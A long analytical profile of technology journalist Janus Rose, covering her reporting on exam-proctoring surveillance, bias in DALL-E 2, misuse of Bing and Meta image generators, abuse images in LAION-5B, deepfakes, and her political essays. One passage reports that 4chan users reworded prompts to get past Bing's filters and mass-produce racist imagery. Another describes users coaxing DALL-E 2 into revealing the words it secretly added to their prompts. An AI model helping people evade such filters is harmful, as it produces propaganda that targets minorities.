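# Janus Rose: technology journalist and former Motherboard senior editor

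## Early writing, privacy teaching and reporting on exam surveillance, to 2021

Janus Rose is a writer, editor and educator in New York City who reports on how surveillance and artificial intelligence (AI) affect activists and marginalized people. From 2019 to 2024 she was a senior editor at Motherboard, Vice Media's technology news site. Since Vice wound down its website in 2024, she has written for 404 Media, a technology news site that four former Motherboard journalists founded in August 2023 and own, and for Aftermath, a site about video games and internet culture.

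### Writing and teaching before Motherboard

Rose had covered technology and privacy for more than a decade before Motherboard hired her. Talking Biz News lists The New Yorker, Slate and The Verge among the outlets that had published her. Pioneer Works' *Janus Rose*, a short biography from her technology residency at the Brooklyn arts and science center, adds Dazed and Al Jazeera. Aftermath's *Janus Rose* adds The Intercept and the Village Voice. During the residency, she was studying how machine learning affects activists and marginalized communities.

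Pioneer Works also calls her an educator. In December 2018 she gave a talk on "machine readable humans" at the machine learning literacy salon. Two months later she wrote about the same problem for Dazed, a British fashion and culture magazine. Chelsea Manning, the former US Army intelligence analyst imprisoned for releasing classified documents about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, had guest-edited part of an edition and asked seven activists and writers to name the most under-discussed issue facing trans and non-binary Americans. Rose chose algorithms. In *After Doomscroll*, Rose (2024) explained that Manning is a friend and occasional collaborator.

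In *I’m a trans woman*, Rose (2019) defines algorithms as "assertions about how the world should work, implemented through code", so they carry the assumptions of the people who write them. The harm multiplies when a company or government builds such an assertion into a system that handles millions of people. She argues that it falls hardest on immigrants, people of color, trans people and other marginalized groups, whatever the designers intended.

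Her main example is gender recognition, a form of face recognition that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. Rose objects that appearance alone cannot determine anyone's gender and that the software allows only two answers. She likens this to a leaked memo in which the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed to define gender in law as male or female, fixed by a person's genitals at birth. She writes that trans people would find it much harder to live in society if hospitals, lenders or the managers of public bathrooms relied on such software.

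The cases she could cite in 2019 were smaller than what she predicted. In 2017, an advertising screen at a pizza restaurant in Oslo crashed, revealing that it was sorting passers-by by gender, ethnicity and age. It showed pizza to people it classed as men and salad to people it classed as women. At the University of North Carolina at Wilmington, researchers had collected YouTube videos in which trans people documented their changing faces, and used them to train software to recognize people before and after hormone therapy. The professor in charge defended the project to The Verge by suggesting that a terrorist could take hormones to evade face recognition at a border. Rose thought this ludicrous, since the treatment takes years and changes the body, in some ways permanently. The people in the videos had not agreed to take part, and many trans people transition to leave a former name and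 appearance behind.

The Wilmington project is the strongest evidence in the essay because the harm does not depend on the software making errors. A system that matched every pair of photographs correctly would expose more people, so better training data, the usual remedy for biased software, would make this problem worse.

Rose then turns to a Stanford system that its developers said could identify sexual orientation from a face, and to Chinese research that claimed to predict criminality the same way. She calls both a revival of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from facial features. She blames a feedback loop in which software learns from people already placed in a category, then assigns everyone who resembles them to it. This explanation fits the crime research well, because a criminal record reflects whom the police chose to stop as well as what that person did,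 and Rose points out that police and courts disproportionately affect poor people, immigrants and people of color. It fits the Stanford research less well, because the police don't determine who is labeled gay. Rose concludes that a harmful algorithm is sometimes doing what its makers wanted, and that citizens have to refuse it.

### A beat called algorithmic justice

Motherboard hired Rose in July 2019 as a senior editor with a focus on algorithmic justice, labor and resilience, Talking Biz News reported. Algorithmic justice concerns who is harmed when software sorts, scores or monitors people, and how to prevent that harm. A reporter on this beat asks whether a system works, who chose its categories, whether the people subject to it agreed to be, and who they can appeal to when it makes a mistake about them. Rose later asked the same questions about image generators.

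Rose shared the subject of labor with Edward Ongweso Jr., whom Motherboard hired at the same time as a staff writer on labor and technology. "Resilience", the vaguest of the three terms, probably meant the ways people protect themselves and one another. She was still covering that subject years later, when she reported for 404 Media on a New York rave where trans people learned to become less visible online.

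### The exam surveillance investigation

In September 2020, Vice's Motherboard published *Students Are Rebelling Against Eye-Tracking Exam Surveillance Tools*, which Rose reported with Todd Feathers. The joint byline does not show which findings were Rose's. The article covered proctoring software, which replaces the person who watches for cheating in an exam hall.

Students had objected to such programs well before the pandemic. EdSurge's *Students Protest Anti-Cheating Trackers During Online Course Testing* (2015) relayed a New York Times report on protests against Proctortrack, a program that recorded eye and face movements, sent instructors footage of students stretching or looking away, and rated each student's "integrity" as high or low. Use of these programs grew during the Covid-19 pandemic. Universities moved exams into students' homes within weeks, and proctoring companies took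 in millions of dollars from thousands of colleges, according to The Washington Post. One student's tweet about the monitoring drew more than 100,000 likes.

The article focuses on Proctorio, a program that runs inside the Chrome web browser. During an exam, it uses the webcam to follow the student's eyes and head and the microphone to pick up noise in the room. It also logs how often the student moves the mouse, scrolls, clicks and presses keys. It marks moments that look suspicious, which the instructor can review afterwards.

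According to Proctorio's training documents for universities, the software compares each student with others taking the same exam and rates the student's "suspicion level" at any moment as low, moderate or high. It flags students for abnormality if they look away from the screen more or less than their classmates do. The same rule applies to keystrokes, clicks and other measures. Any variation outside the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around their average, triggers a flag.

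Taken literally, that threshold is very low. If glances away from the screen follow a bell curve, about 32 percent of students fall more than one standard deviation from the average, and with two unrelated measures about 53 percent would be flagged on at least one. A cutoff of two standard deviations on a single measure would flag just under 5 percent, or about nine students in a class of 200, even if nobody had cheated. A test of this kind can identify unusual students, but it can't establish whether they were dishonest.

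Shea Swauger, a research librarian at the University of Colorado Denver's Auraria Library, made a similar point, telling Vice that Proctorio's programmers were in effect "defining, mathematically, the ideal student body" and treating every departure from it as grounds for suspicion. He expected the extra scrutiny to fall on students with physical or cognitive disabilities, or conditions such as anxiety and ADHD.

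Erik Johnson was about to start his first year at Miami University, in Ohio, when he learned that two of his professors would require Proctorio. He voiced his concerns on Twitter and posted a simple analysis of the software's code on the text-sharing site Pastebin. Soon afterwards he found that Proctorio had barred his IP address from its services. The company's chief executive, Mike Olsen, sent him a direct message demanding that he take the posts down, and Johnson refused. The ban could have left him unable to take his exams, but his professors let him do without the software. The dispute continued into 2021, when Holbert described it in *Miami student faces legal battle against Proctorio* for the local Oxford Observer.

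Students at Miami also petitioned against the software. In *End Proctorio Use At Miami University*, they asked for open-notes exams, which need no such monitoring, or another form of supervision. They pointed out that Proctorio's own terms of service forbid a university to make the software compulsory and require it to offer an alternative. If they read the terms correctly, the university owed every student what Johnson got from two flexible professors.

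Johnson was one of several critics who heard from proctoring companies. When Swauger published a peer-reviewed article against algorithmic proctoring in the journal *Hybrid Pedagogy*, Proctorio demanded a retraction, which the editors refused. After Ian Linkletter, a learning technology specialist at the University of British Columbia, shared Proctorio's training videos and documents on Twitter, the company asked a court to stop him. A rival company, ProctorU, threatened to sue the faculty association of the University of California Santa Barbara for defamation and copyright infringement after the association urged the university to end its contract. ProctorU never sued, but the threat made professors less willing to discuss the software. Jennifer Holt, one of the first professors to raise questions, would not talk about ProctorU with the reporters. Olsen said that Proctorio welcomed public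 criticism and acted only when people shared records the company had not published. That explanation fits Linkletter's case better than Swauger's, because Swauger had published a journal article.

Students objected to the face recognition as well as to the discomfort of a camera in the bedroom. Ahmed Alamri, an Arab-American law graduate, spent a week trying to register for a practice version of the California bar exam through another program, ExamSoft. Its face recognition rejected every attempt, citing poor lighting. He changed rooms, backgrounds and lamps, and estimated that he had tried as many as 75 times. He suspected that the software was mistaking his skin color for bad light. This is one person's account, but tests had also found face recognition less accurate on people with darker skin, particularly women of color. Two students asked the state supreme court to cancel the exam. According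 to their petition, test takers would have to pass eight face checks, and failing one would end the test.

The petitioners had also surveyed 1,413 law students preparing for the bar. In the five non-white groups that Vice lists, between 71.5 percent (Asian and Pacific Islander respondents) and 91.7 percent (Native American respondents) said they would lack a reliable internet connection during the exam or were unsure of having one. Vice gives no figure for white students, so the survey is weak evidence of a racial gap, but it is good evidence that many candidates worried about their connection. By then Louisiana, Oregon and Wisconsin had scrapped their upcoming bar exams under pressure from students.

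The companies replied that cheating is common and that people, not software, decide who has cheated. According to Motherboard's 2020 article, they cited research estimating that 50 to 70 percent of college students will try to cheat. ProctorU's chief executive, Scott MacFarland, warned that dropping proctoring would make an already severe problem worse. He compared his product to the cameras in banks and convenience stores, which nobody proposes to take down. The estimate, if right, is a reason to act against cheating, but it does not show how much cheating the software prevents or whether changing the exam would prevent more. The comparison is a weaker argument, because bank cameras do not film customers at home or score them on how much they blink or fidget compared with other customers.

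Olsen said that Proctorio makes no academic decisions and only gives teachers a quicker way to review an exam. Teachers choose which behaviors to monitor and judge what a flag means. Miami University's *Proctorio*, a guide for instructors, similarly states that no Proctorio report unequivocally indicates misconduct, and that instructors should use the program only when necessary, for high-stakes exams. But students at several universities told Feathers and Rose that teachers often made these choices without guidance or limits from the administration. Rohan Singh, a computer engineering student at Michigan State University, had noticed that the professors who chose Respondus, a similar program, tended to be the ones most ready to report students for dishonesty. The review therefore depends on how careful each teacher is, and teachers do it after seeing the student marked as suspicious.

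Research gave little support to either side in 2020. Vice cites a 2018 study of 2,686 students in 29 courses, in which students without Proctorio reportedly scored 2.2 percent lower than students with it. The study attributed the difference to cheating by the unmonitored group, but cheating should raise grades, so the article probably reversed the result. A 2019 study of 631 students found more anxiety among monitored students, and worse results among the more anxious. If both studies are right, a drop in grades under proctoring is hard to interpret, because nervous honest students and students who could no longer cheat would both score lower.

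Later research had not settled this by 2026. Some studies had found that students perform the same with or without remote proctoring and others had found a difference, though several agreed that proctored exams are more stressful. Students were also less hostile to proctoring than the petitions suggest. Balash and colleagues studied students' attitudes during the first year of the pandemic and found that they disliked the intrusion on their privacy but considered it a reasonable tradeoff for taking exams without risking their health. That tradeoff made most sense while taking an exam in person carried a serious risk of infection.

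## Reporting on generative AI at Motherboard, 2022 to early 2024

In 2022 Motherboard's coverage of biased software turned to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound after training on large collections of human work. On April 6 of that year, OpenAI gave a limited number of people access to DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions.

### DALL-E 2 and the hidden words

That month Motherboard published *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist, Shocking No One*. Rose may not have written it, since Vice's list of its articles on DALL-E, titled *DALL-E*, gives no author. She did write Motherboard's report that June on DALL-E 2's realistic faces of people who do not exist.

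The April article's examples came from OpenAI's preview material. The word "CEO" produced only white-looking men in business suits, while "nurse" and "personal assistant" produced women. Hyperallergic's *"DALL-E," the New AI Artist Who Can Draw Anything* credited the CEO result to a reporter at Vice, but OpenAI had disclosed it and had also admitted that the system "inherits various biases from its training data".

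That inheritance works through captioned images. *A sign that spells* (Offert and Phan, 2024) describes CLIP, the component that connects words to pictures. CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned images to turn each picture or phrase into a list of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. A second component then refines random noise into an image that matches the user's words. If most pictures of doctors in the training data show men, the system will generally draw a man, an example given in New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). Because the system looks for the best match every time, a group that makes up a majority of the data can also make up nearly all of the results. Offert and Phan cite a 2023 study led by Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, in which 97 percent of DALL-E 2's images for prompts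 such as "CEO" or "director" looked white and male.

Developers' choices matter too. OpenAI reported in June 2022 that filtering violent and sexual pictures out of the training data had made women appear less often, perhaps because women were sexualized more than men in the data.

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced a fix for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". After the fix, users in its internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave no starting figure. If it was comparing shares of users, at most about 8 percent could have said this before the fix, because 12 times any larger share would exceed 100 percent. The share afterwards could have been anywhere from very low to nearly 100 percent.

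OpenAI did not explain the technique, but users worked out within days that it was adding words to their prompts without telling them. Andy Baio, a Twitter user, typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for a person holding a sign, ended the prompt at "that says", and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

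Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called this a "sticking plaster" that left the culture behind the data unchanged. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected to the secrecy, which prevented the public from judging how biased the model was. Offert and Phan concluded that OpenAI had fixed the user instead of the model. In the 2022 version of their paper, they also argued that the model made no statistical error, because it accurately portrayed the whiteness that has dominated Western visual culture.

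These criticisms describe the model accurately, though Offert and Phan grant that the images improved. How much they improved is less clear. According to *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), 70 percent of 50 DALL-E 2 images for the word "person" showed men, at least 70 percent showed white people, and none showed anyone of East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern descent. With only 50 images, the margin of error on the 70 percent figures is about 13 percentage points. Stable Diffusion, a rival system, produced images of women 66 percent of the time. Luccioni's study also appeared in 2023. If the images in both studies were made after the fix, the fix left much of the bias in place.

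OpenAI kept using the method in DALL-E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that people in the company's trial images were mostly white, young and female, so the company had ChatGPT rewrite prompts to describe more diverse people. Users could now read the rewritten prompt, which addresses much of Aitken's objection but none of Wachter's.

### Mickey Mouse with a rifle

On October 6, 2023, Vice published *Generative AI Is a Disaster, and Companies Don't Seem to Really Care*, by Rose and Jordan Pearson. Microsoft had built OpenAI's image generator into its Bing search engine, and users were sharing pictures of SpongeBob flying a plane into the World Trade Center. Motherboard tried the tool and easily got images of Mickey Mouse holding an AR-15 rifle, armed Lego figures plotting a murder, and Disney characters as guards at Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where American soldiers tortured detainees.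 Meta had added a sticker generator to Facebook Messenger, and people had used it to draw Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, bent over naked.

Microsoft replied that nearly 350 of its people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time, and that it was adding filters. Rose and Pearson contrasted this with Microsoft's recent decision to lay off its entire ethics and society team. Meta sent a standard statement saying that its models could return inappropriate outputs and would improve, but did not answer questions about its safety practices for the stickers.

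The article includes an objection to its own headline from Stella Biderman, a researcher at the AI research group EleutherAI, who told Vice to ask who, if anyone, is harmed. People who look for a cartoon of a busty Karl Marx in a dress and get one are not harmed. She thought a system could do harm if it repeatedly showed violent or sexual pictures to people who did not ask for them, or made photorealistic images that could serve as revenge porn. By that measure, most of Motherboard's own examples were embarrassing but harmless. The article's more serious case came from 404 Media, which had reported that users of the forum 4chan were mass-producing racist propaganda with Bing. The users reworded a prompt to get around the filters and generate a picture of Black men chasing a white woman.

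Biderman also argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe, because "no single consistent notion of safety" fits every use. What suits a primary school may not suit anyone else. Rose and Pearson accept this but still hold companies responsible for basic guardrails, comparing the tools to guns sold without safeties. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are narrow, since a company can refuse to make sexual pictures of real people without deciding what is safe for everyone.

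Microsoft began to block prompts linked to the September 11 attacks, according to a headline collected in OECD's *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023). Users soon complained that Bing's broad filters were rejecting harmless requests, including some prompts that Bing itself had suggested.

### Abuse images and deepfakes

Rose's reports that winter covered harms that clearly meet Biderman's test. On December 20, 2023, she wrote about the discovery of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of links to 5 billion images that the nonprofit LAION had gathered from the web. Developers had used LAION's data to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. 404 Media reported that researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had found 3,226 suspected instances and that outside checks had confirmed 1,008 of them. The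 researchers compared digital fingerprints of the files with those of known abuse images and analyzed the images themselves. Some of the material came from mainstream social media, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

In Vice's *Child Sex Abuse Material Was Found In a Major AI Dataset* (2023), Rose argued that researchers had predicted this for years and that companies had ignored them. She quoted Luccioni, who said that nobody wants to work on data "because it's not sexy", and that no one can remove material from a model that has already trained on it. Abeba Birhane, who had led an earlier study of such datasets, said the closed datasets at OpenAI, Meta and Google were surely much worse. Outsiders could not inspect those datasets, which was part of Birhane's complaint but also makes her claim a guess.

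404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reports that LAION withdrew the dataset and put a cleaned version back online in 2024. An organization can therefore remove abuse images that investigators have already identified, but fingerprints of known files cannot catch new ones. The suspected images made up fewer than one in a million, which helps explain why nobody found them by browsing. Luccioni's point about finished models also still applies, because cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it.

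A month later, Rose began covering deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people made with AI. On January 16, 2024, she reported on bills in Congress against "AI fraud", under a headline critical of lawmakers for acting "Because Celebrities Are Mad". According to the summary, the bills might also protect "the rest of us". Nine days later, she covered the fake nude pictures of Taylor Swift that had spread across social media, presenting them as an example of what every woman now had to fear.

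Federal law has since added protections for victims, whether or not they are famous. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, though victims usually have to find the images before they can request removal. Rose returned to deepfakes in 2026 with a report on K-pop singers.

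### The Andreessen manifesto

Rose made her fullest statement on AI risk in *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a 'Saint' in Unhinged Manifesto*, published by Vice on October 17, 2023. The article covers the 5,200-word "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen argues that free markets and unrestricted AI can solve problems from car crashes to pandemics, and that any slowing of AI will cause deaths it could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

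The headline refers to Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, whom Andreessen names among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Marinetti wrote the *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909, which celebrated technology and destruction, and co-wrote the *Fascist Manifesto* ten years later. Andreessen may have meant only the first, but Rose replies that he could have picked another futurist. She thinks it notable that a major investment firm published this and that the technology press repeated it uncritically, though she finds none of it shocking in itself.

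Her broader criticism is of effective accelerationism (e/acc), the view that AI should be developed as fast as possible with few restrictions. She calls it and its "counterparts", effective altruism and longtermism, the official ideology of Silicon Valley. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. Longtermists hold that protecting people in the far future is among the most important moral tasks. Both movements have supplied money and staff to AI safety, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophes from future systems. Rose writes from the perspective of AI ethics, which deals with harms AI systems cause now, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation.

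Her argument starts from the inequality, discrimination and environmental damage that researchers have already documented. Andreessen dismisses these harms in favor of a marvelous future. Other wealthy technologists warn of a future in which an artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human or greater abilities, destroys humanity. Rose thinks both stories make AI seem too momentous to leave to ordinary politics and cast the people who build it as the ones to manage it. She writes that effective accelerationists have funded nonprofits and lobbyists to promote a version of "AI safety" that amounts to an unregulated market run by billionaires. She adds that the same people were behind a recent letter warning of apocalypse unless rich executives get "exactly what they want".

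She supports this by quoting a Wired essay in which Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, wrote that the field promises an "unimaginably great future" while "proliferating products harming marginalized groups in the now". The essay was about effective altruism, as is clear from its headline, but Rose presents it as being about effective accelerationism.

Andreessen's manifesto is evidence against the grouping. Rose mentions sustainability, tech ethics and risk management from its list of enemies, but the first item is "existential risk", the term that longtermists and many AI safety researchers use for threats to humanity's survival. The list also includes the precautionary principle and "trust and safety". In the same sentence, Andreessen attacks both Rose's allies and the people she describes as his partners. His remark about murder applies most directly to anyone who wants to slow AI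 down.

Rose does not name the letter, but two public statements from 2023 come close to her description. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It wanted governments to impose the pause if companies would not agree to it. The leading companies did not want a pause and did not adopt one. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy, so executives could sign it without committing to any, and Sam Altman of OpenAI did.

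Safety groups' later requests to lawmakers fit her account even less. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Whether or not these proposals are misguided, both would regulate the market.

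In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres gave a better defense of the grouping than Rose does, arguing that these movements share origins, funders and a view of history in which advanced AI decides humanity's fate. That is largely true of effective altruism's longtermist wing and of effective accelerationism. But movements that share all this can still disagree bitterly over whether governments should restrain AI, and that disagreement is what matters for Rose's claim about regulation.

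Her suspicion of the executives holds up much better. Elon Musk, whom she names as a proponent of the ideology, signed the call for a pause in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Altman signed the statement on extinction, and his company then fought a bill meant to reduce catastrophic risk. A warning about the future can make a company look responsible and its product look powerful without committing the company to anything. Andreessen had made a similar charge in a June 2023 essay, writing that some executives stood to profit from fears of AI because regulation would shield them from competitors. He wanted fewer rules, however, while Rose wanted companies to answer for what their products were already doing.

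Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that talk of apocalypse distracts the public from present harm and found little evidence for it. In their survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments cannot show how companies, donors and legislators divide their limited time and money, which was Gebru's main concern. Talk of apocalypse could plausibly still distract them from work like the neglected checks on LAION-5B.

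## The end of Vice's newsroom and Rose's work since 2024

### Vice stops publishing

Vice Media was already in financial trouble when Rose wrote about Andreessen's manifesto and the Taylor Swift deepfakes. It filed for bankruptcy in 2023, and a consortium led by Fortress Investment Group bought it for $350 million. Rappler, citing The Guardian, reports job cuts in April and November of that year. Layoffs in those years had largely eliminated Vice's sports and technology sections, according to the sports media site Awful Announcing (2024).

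On February 22, 2024, Vice's chief executive, Bruce Dixon, told staff in a memo that the company would lay off several hundred people and stop publishing on Vice.com, Fortune (2024) reported. Vice was also looking for a buyer for Refinery29, its lifestyle site. Dixon wrote that it was "no longer cost-effective" to distribute digital content as Vice had been doing. The company would become a studio and look for established media companies to carry its work, including news. Employees were locked out of their company email that day. The next day, Maher (2024) reported in *Vice Media to lay off ‘several hundred’ staff and stop publishing* that they still did not know whether the website would remain live. The site stayed online with Motherboard's old articles, and Vice began publishing there again later that year.

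Rose's report on the Swift images had appeared four weeks before the memo. Her later biographies list her as a former senior editor at Vice but don't give the date or circumstances of her departure, so she may have lost her job in the February layoffs or left shortly before them.

Four of her colleagues, Jason Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox, had left the previous summer and started 404 Media in August 2023. Rose was still writing for Motherboard that October. In their opening announcement, the founders blamed the failure of companies like Vice on venture capital, the pursuit of growth above all else, and spending on offices, executives and consultants, rather than on a lack of readers. They planned to "pay journalists to do journalism", fund the site through subscriptions, and keep articles that relied mainly on public records free. Their explanation for these failures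 served their own interests, since they were asking readers for money, but Vice's bankruptcy fits it well.

### Resistance, organizing and posting

By May 2024 Rose was writing about political resistance for Aftermath. Her essay there, *The Avalanche Guide To Insurrection*, is about *Final Fantasy VII*, a 1997 role-playing game that opens with the player helping to blow up a power station. The player's group, Avalanche, is fighting Shinra, an electric company that drains the planet's life force for profit. Rose had been replaying the story in its recent remakes while students across the United States protested against Israel's attacks on Gaza.

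Rose argues that the game taught players that governments smear militant opponents through the media, then punish whole communities and blame the resisters for the damage. She saw the same pattern in how politicians and university administrators described the student protesters. She writes that as a teenager she was taught to see criticism of Israel as hatred of Jews, and began to doubt this after reading about earlier resistance groups. She concludes that when "order" means a slow decline into disaster, people can either accept their fate or oppose it "by any means necessary".

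This conclusion is easier to reach in the game than in real life, because the game's writers can establish that the planet is dying, that the reactor is killing it and, in the remake, that Shinra caused the deadly aftermath of the bombing. Real saboteurs have to guess at all of this, and at whether sabotage will work. Rose mentions the debate over whether the Earth Liberation Front, the environmental group she sees as Avalanche's model, was effective or too extreme, but she does not explore it. When Avalanche's leader later regrets the bombing, she finds the scene awkward and thinks it misses the bigger picture, though it is the only point in her account where anyone asks what the bombing did to bystanders.

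Nine months later, soon after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Rose gave much milder examples of resistance in *You Can't Post Your Way Out of Fascism*. She told Trump's opponents to spend less time reacting to him online. She starts from a warning she attributes to Jean-Paul Sartre and Hannah Arendt, that a flood of lies is meant to exhaust people more than to persuade them. Answering a lie on social media spreads it further. The platforms reward the answer with attention, so posting comes to feel like activism when it is "at best a coping mechanism". Anger that might have gone into organizing goes into replies instead. Rose thinks this suits both authoritarians and the technology billionaires who had backed Trump.

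Rose's alternative is to organize with neighbors. In the week after the inauguration, she had seen large groups in New York prepare to defend migrants against immigration raids and hand out food and winter clothes to homeless people. Volunteers in Chicago were keeping watch at places where migrants were most exposed. In Los Angeles, groups that had been feeding people displaced by the January wildfires were also teaching residents how to resist raids. Some of these groups coordinated through Discord, a group chat service, and secure messaging apps, but Rose stresses that all of the efforts grew out of existing networks of neighbors and organizers, some of whom had been doing this work for decades.

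Rose's argument depends on posting replacing organizing, and she offers little evidence that it does. She writes that researchers have found that viral outrage "actually reduces the effectiveness of collective action", without naming them or describing what they measured. Even as she words it, the finding doesn't show that posting replaces organizing, because outrage could weaken a campaign by putting off possible supporters while everyone who posts still turns up to meetings. To support her argument, a study would have to find that people organize less because they post, and that they wouldn't otherwise have spent the time on something else, such as watching television.

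Her example from the right also weakens her argument. She credits Moms for Liberty, a group that campaigns to remove books from schools, with winning power one school board at a time, and says other reactionaries took their grievances national by "moving from online outrage to on-the-ground community organizing". By that account, outrage came first and seems to have supplied the recruits. The lesson for Trump's opponents would be to give angry people something to do next, which is different from telling them to log off.

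Neighbors also cannot do everything that opponents of a national government need. A group in Queens can watch its own streets, but to hold a protest in fifty cities on one day, or to learn which arguments are winning over voters elsewhere, it has to reach distant strangers. Posting is an easy way to do that. A platform owned by one of Trump's allies is a poor place to organize against him, but that is a reason to switch platforms rather than stop posting.

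Rose took much of her argument from the sociologist Katherine Cross, whom she had interviewed on stage at the launch of Cross's book *Log Off* in May 2024. The book's claim is narrower than Rose's and easier to defend. Cross (2024) recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic people on Twitter were calling for universal health care, and that within months they were mostly berating one another about masks. She concludes that social media is good at putting pressure on individuals but bad at building the power to change a law. She thinks it can still do good when it helps people act in their own communities, and she does not ask readers to give it up. Rose similarly concedes that social media is not "fundamentally evil", though her headline and most of her examples give a harsher impression.

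Rose's reporting in 2026 supports Cross's version. Her 404 Media article *K-pop Fans Are Calling Out Creepy Deepfakes of Idols* describes fans who used generative AI to make videos of themselves kissing and cuddling their favorite singers. One video showed a member of the boy group CORTIS, who is a minor, hugging a fan and kissing them on the cheek. Other fans condemned the videos on Reddit and urged people to report whoever made them. Sarah Keith, who studies K-pop fandom at Macquarie University in Australia, told Rose that fans have always made things about their idols, but until now nobody could have mistaken the results for something the idol took part in.

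Rose concludes that, without technical or legal safeguards, social shaming is one of the few deterrents that work. She overstates the lack of legal safeguards, because the label of Blackpink member Jennie had threatened civil and criminal proceedings in March. But a fake hug isn't covered by a law like the Take It Down Act, which applies only to intimate images, and the record companies are awkward defenders of the singers. SM Entertainment, one of the largest, calls generative AI a core part of its business strategy and has released a fully AI-generated music video for its group Aespa. That leaves the other fans, who are only posting. Shaming may work here because the offenders, unlike Trump, care what the forum thinks of them.

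On February 10, 2025, about a week after the posting essay, Aftermath published Rose's *Fantasy At The End Of The World*. According to its subtitle, a new world is possible "only if we log off and put in the work". Her biography at 404 Media also lists work in e-flux Journal, an art magazine.

### Ways around platforms, AI and tracking

Most of Rose's other articles for 404 Media are about people who work around large technology companies. The first, *The Digital Packrat Manifesto*, is about Rose herself and responds to Amazon's decision in February 2025 to stop letting customers download their Kindle books to a computer. She has kept her music, films and books as files on devices she controls for more than two decades, and she argues that people own a digital work only if they can copy it and open it offline.

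Her argument relies on a legal principle called exhaustion. Once a studio sells a DVD, it loses the right to control that disc, so the buyer can lend it, resell it or give it away. Publishers, record labels and film studios have fought the principle for decades by campaigning against used textbooks, used CDs and video rental. Digital distribution gave them two ways around it. Digital rights management (DRM) locks a file to a company's own devices or software, and streaming customers never receive a file. Amazon's terms now state that Kindle books are "licensed, not sold".

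Two of her examples show what customers can lose. Netflix removed a collection of 19 films called "Palestinian Stories" in October 2024, saying it had not renewed the license, and Amazon once deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from people's Kindles. The Amazon example is much stronger, because those readers had bought the book and reasonably thought they owned it, while Netflix subscribers had only rented access to whatever the company chose to carry.

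Exhaustion does not justify everything Rose does, however. It protects people who pass on a copy they bought, but it gives them no right to make more copies, and US law generally forbids breaking a film's copy protection, even for someone who owns the disc. Rose keeps copies of all her films on a home server and writes fondly of file-sharing networks such as Limewire and Soulseek. Her argument shows that buyers have lost something they used to have, but restoring the right to resell would not cover her collection.

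Rose also argues that limited storage forces a collector to choose, and that people pay more attention to music they have chosen than to a playlist an algorithm assembles to suit a mood. She does not expect many readers to follow her example, and admits to sharing a YouTube Premium account because she can't stand the ads. 404 Media later ran her articles on returning to cassettes and on a queer poetry zine that people can read only through Telnet, a protocol older than the web.

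In November 2025 Rose applied the same idea to searching in 404 Media's *'Slop Evader' Lets You Surf the Web Like It's 2022*, about a browser extension by the artist Tega Brain. It returns only pages published before November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. "Slop" is a common name for low-quality AI-generated material. According to Rose's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Browser Extension 'Slop Evader' Lets You Surf the Web Like It's 2022*, the extension uses Google's search system and covers seven sites, including YouTube, Reddit and the parenting forum Mumsnet. It cannot find anything recent, including pages from 404 Media.

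Filtering by a cutoff date avoids the guesswork of software that tries to recognize AI writing, but it also removes everything people have written since. Brain told Rose that she wanted to prompt a collective refusal of AI material, and she hoped search engines would offer filters of their own. DuckDuckGo, a smaller rival to Google, had already added one for AI images that year.

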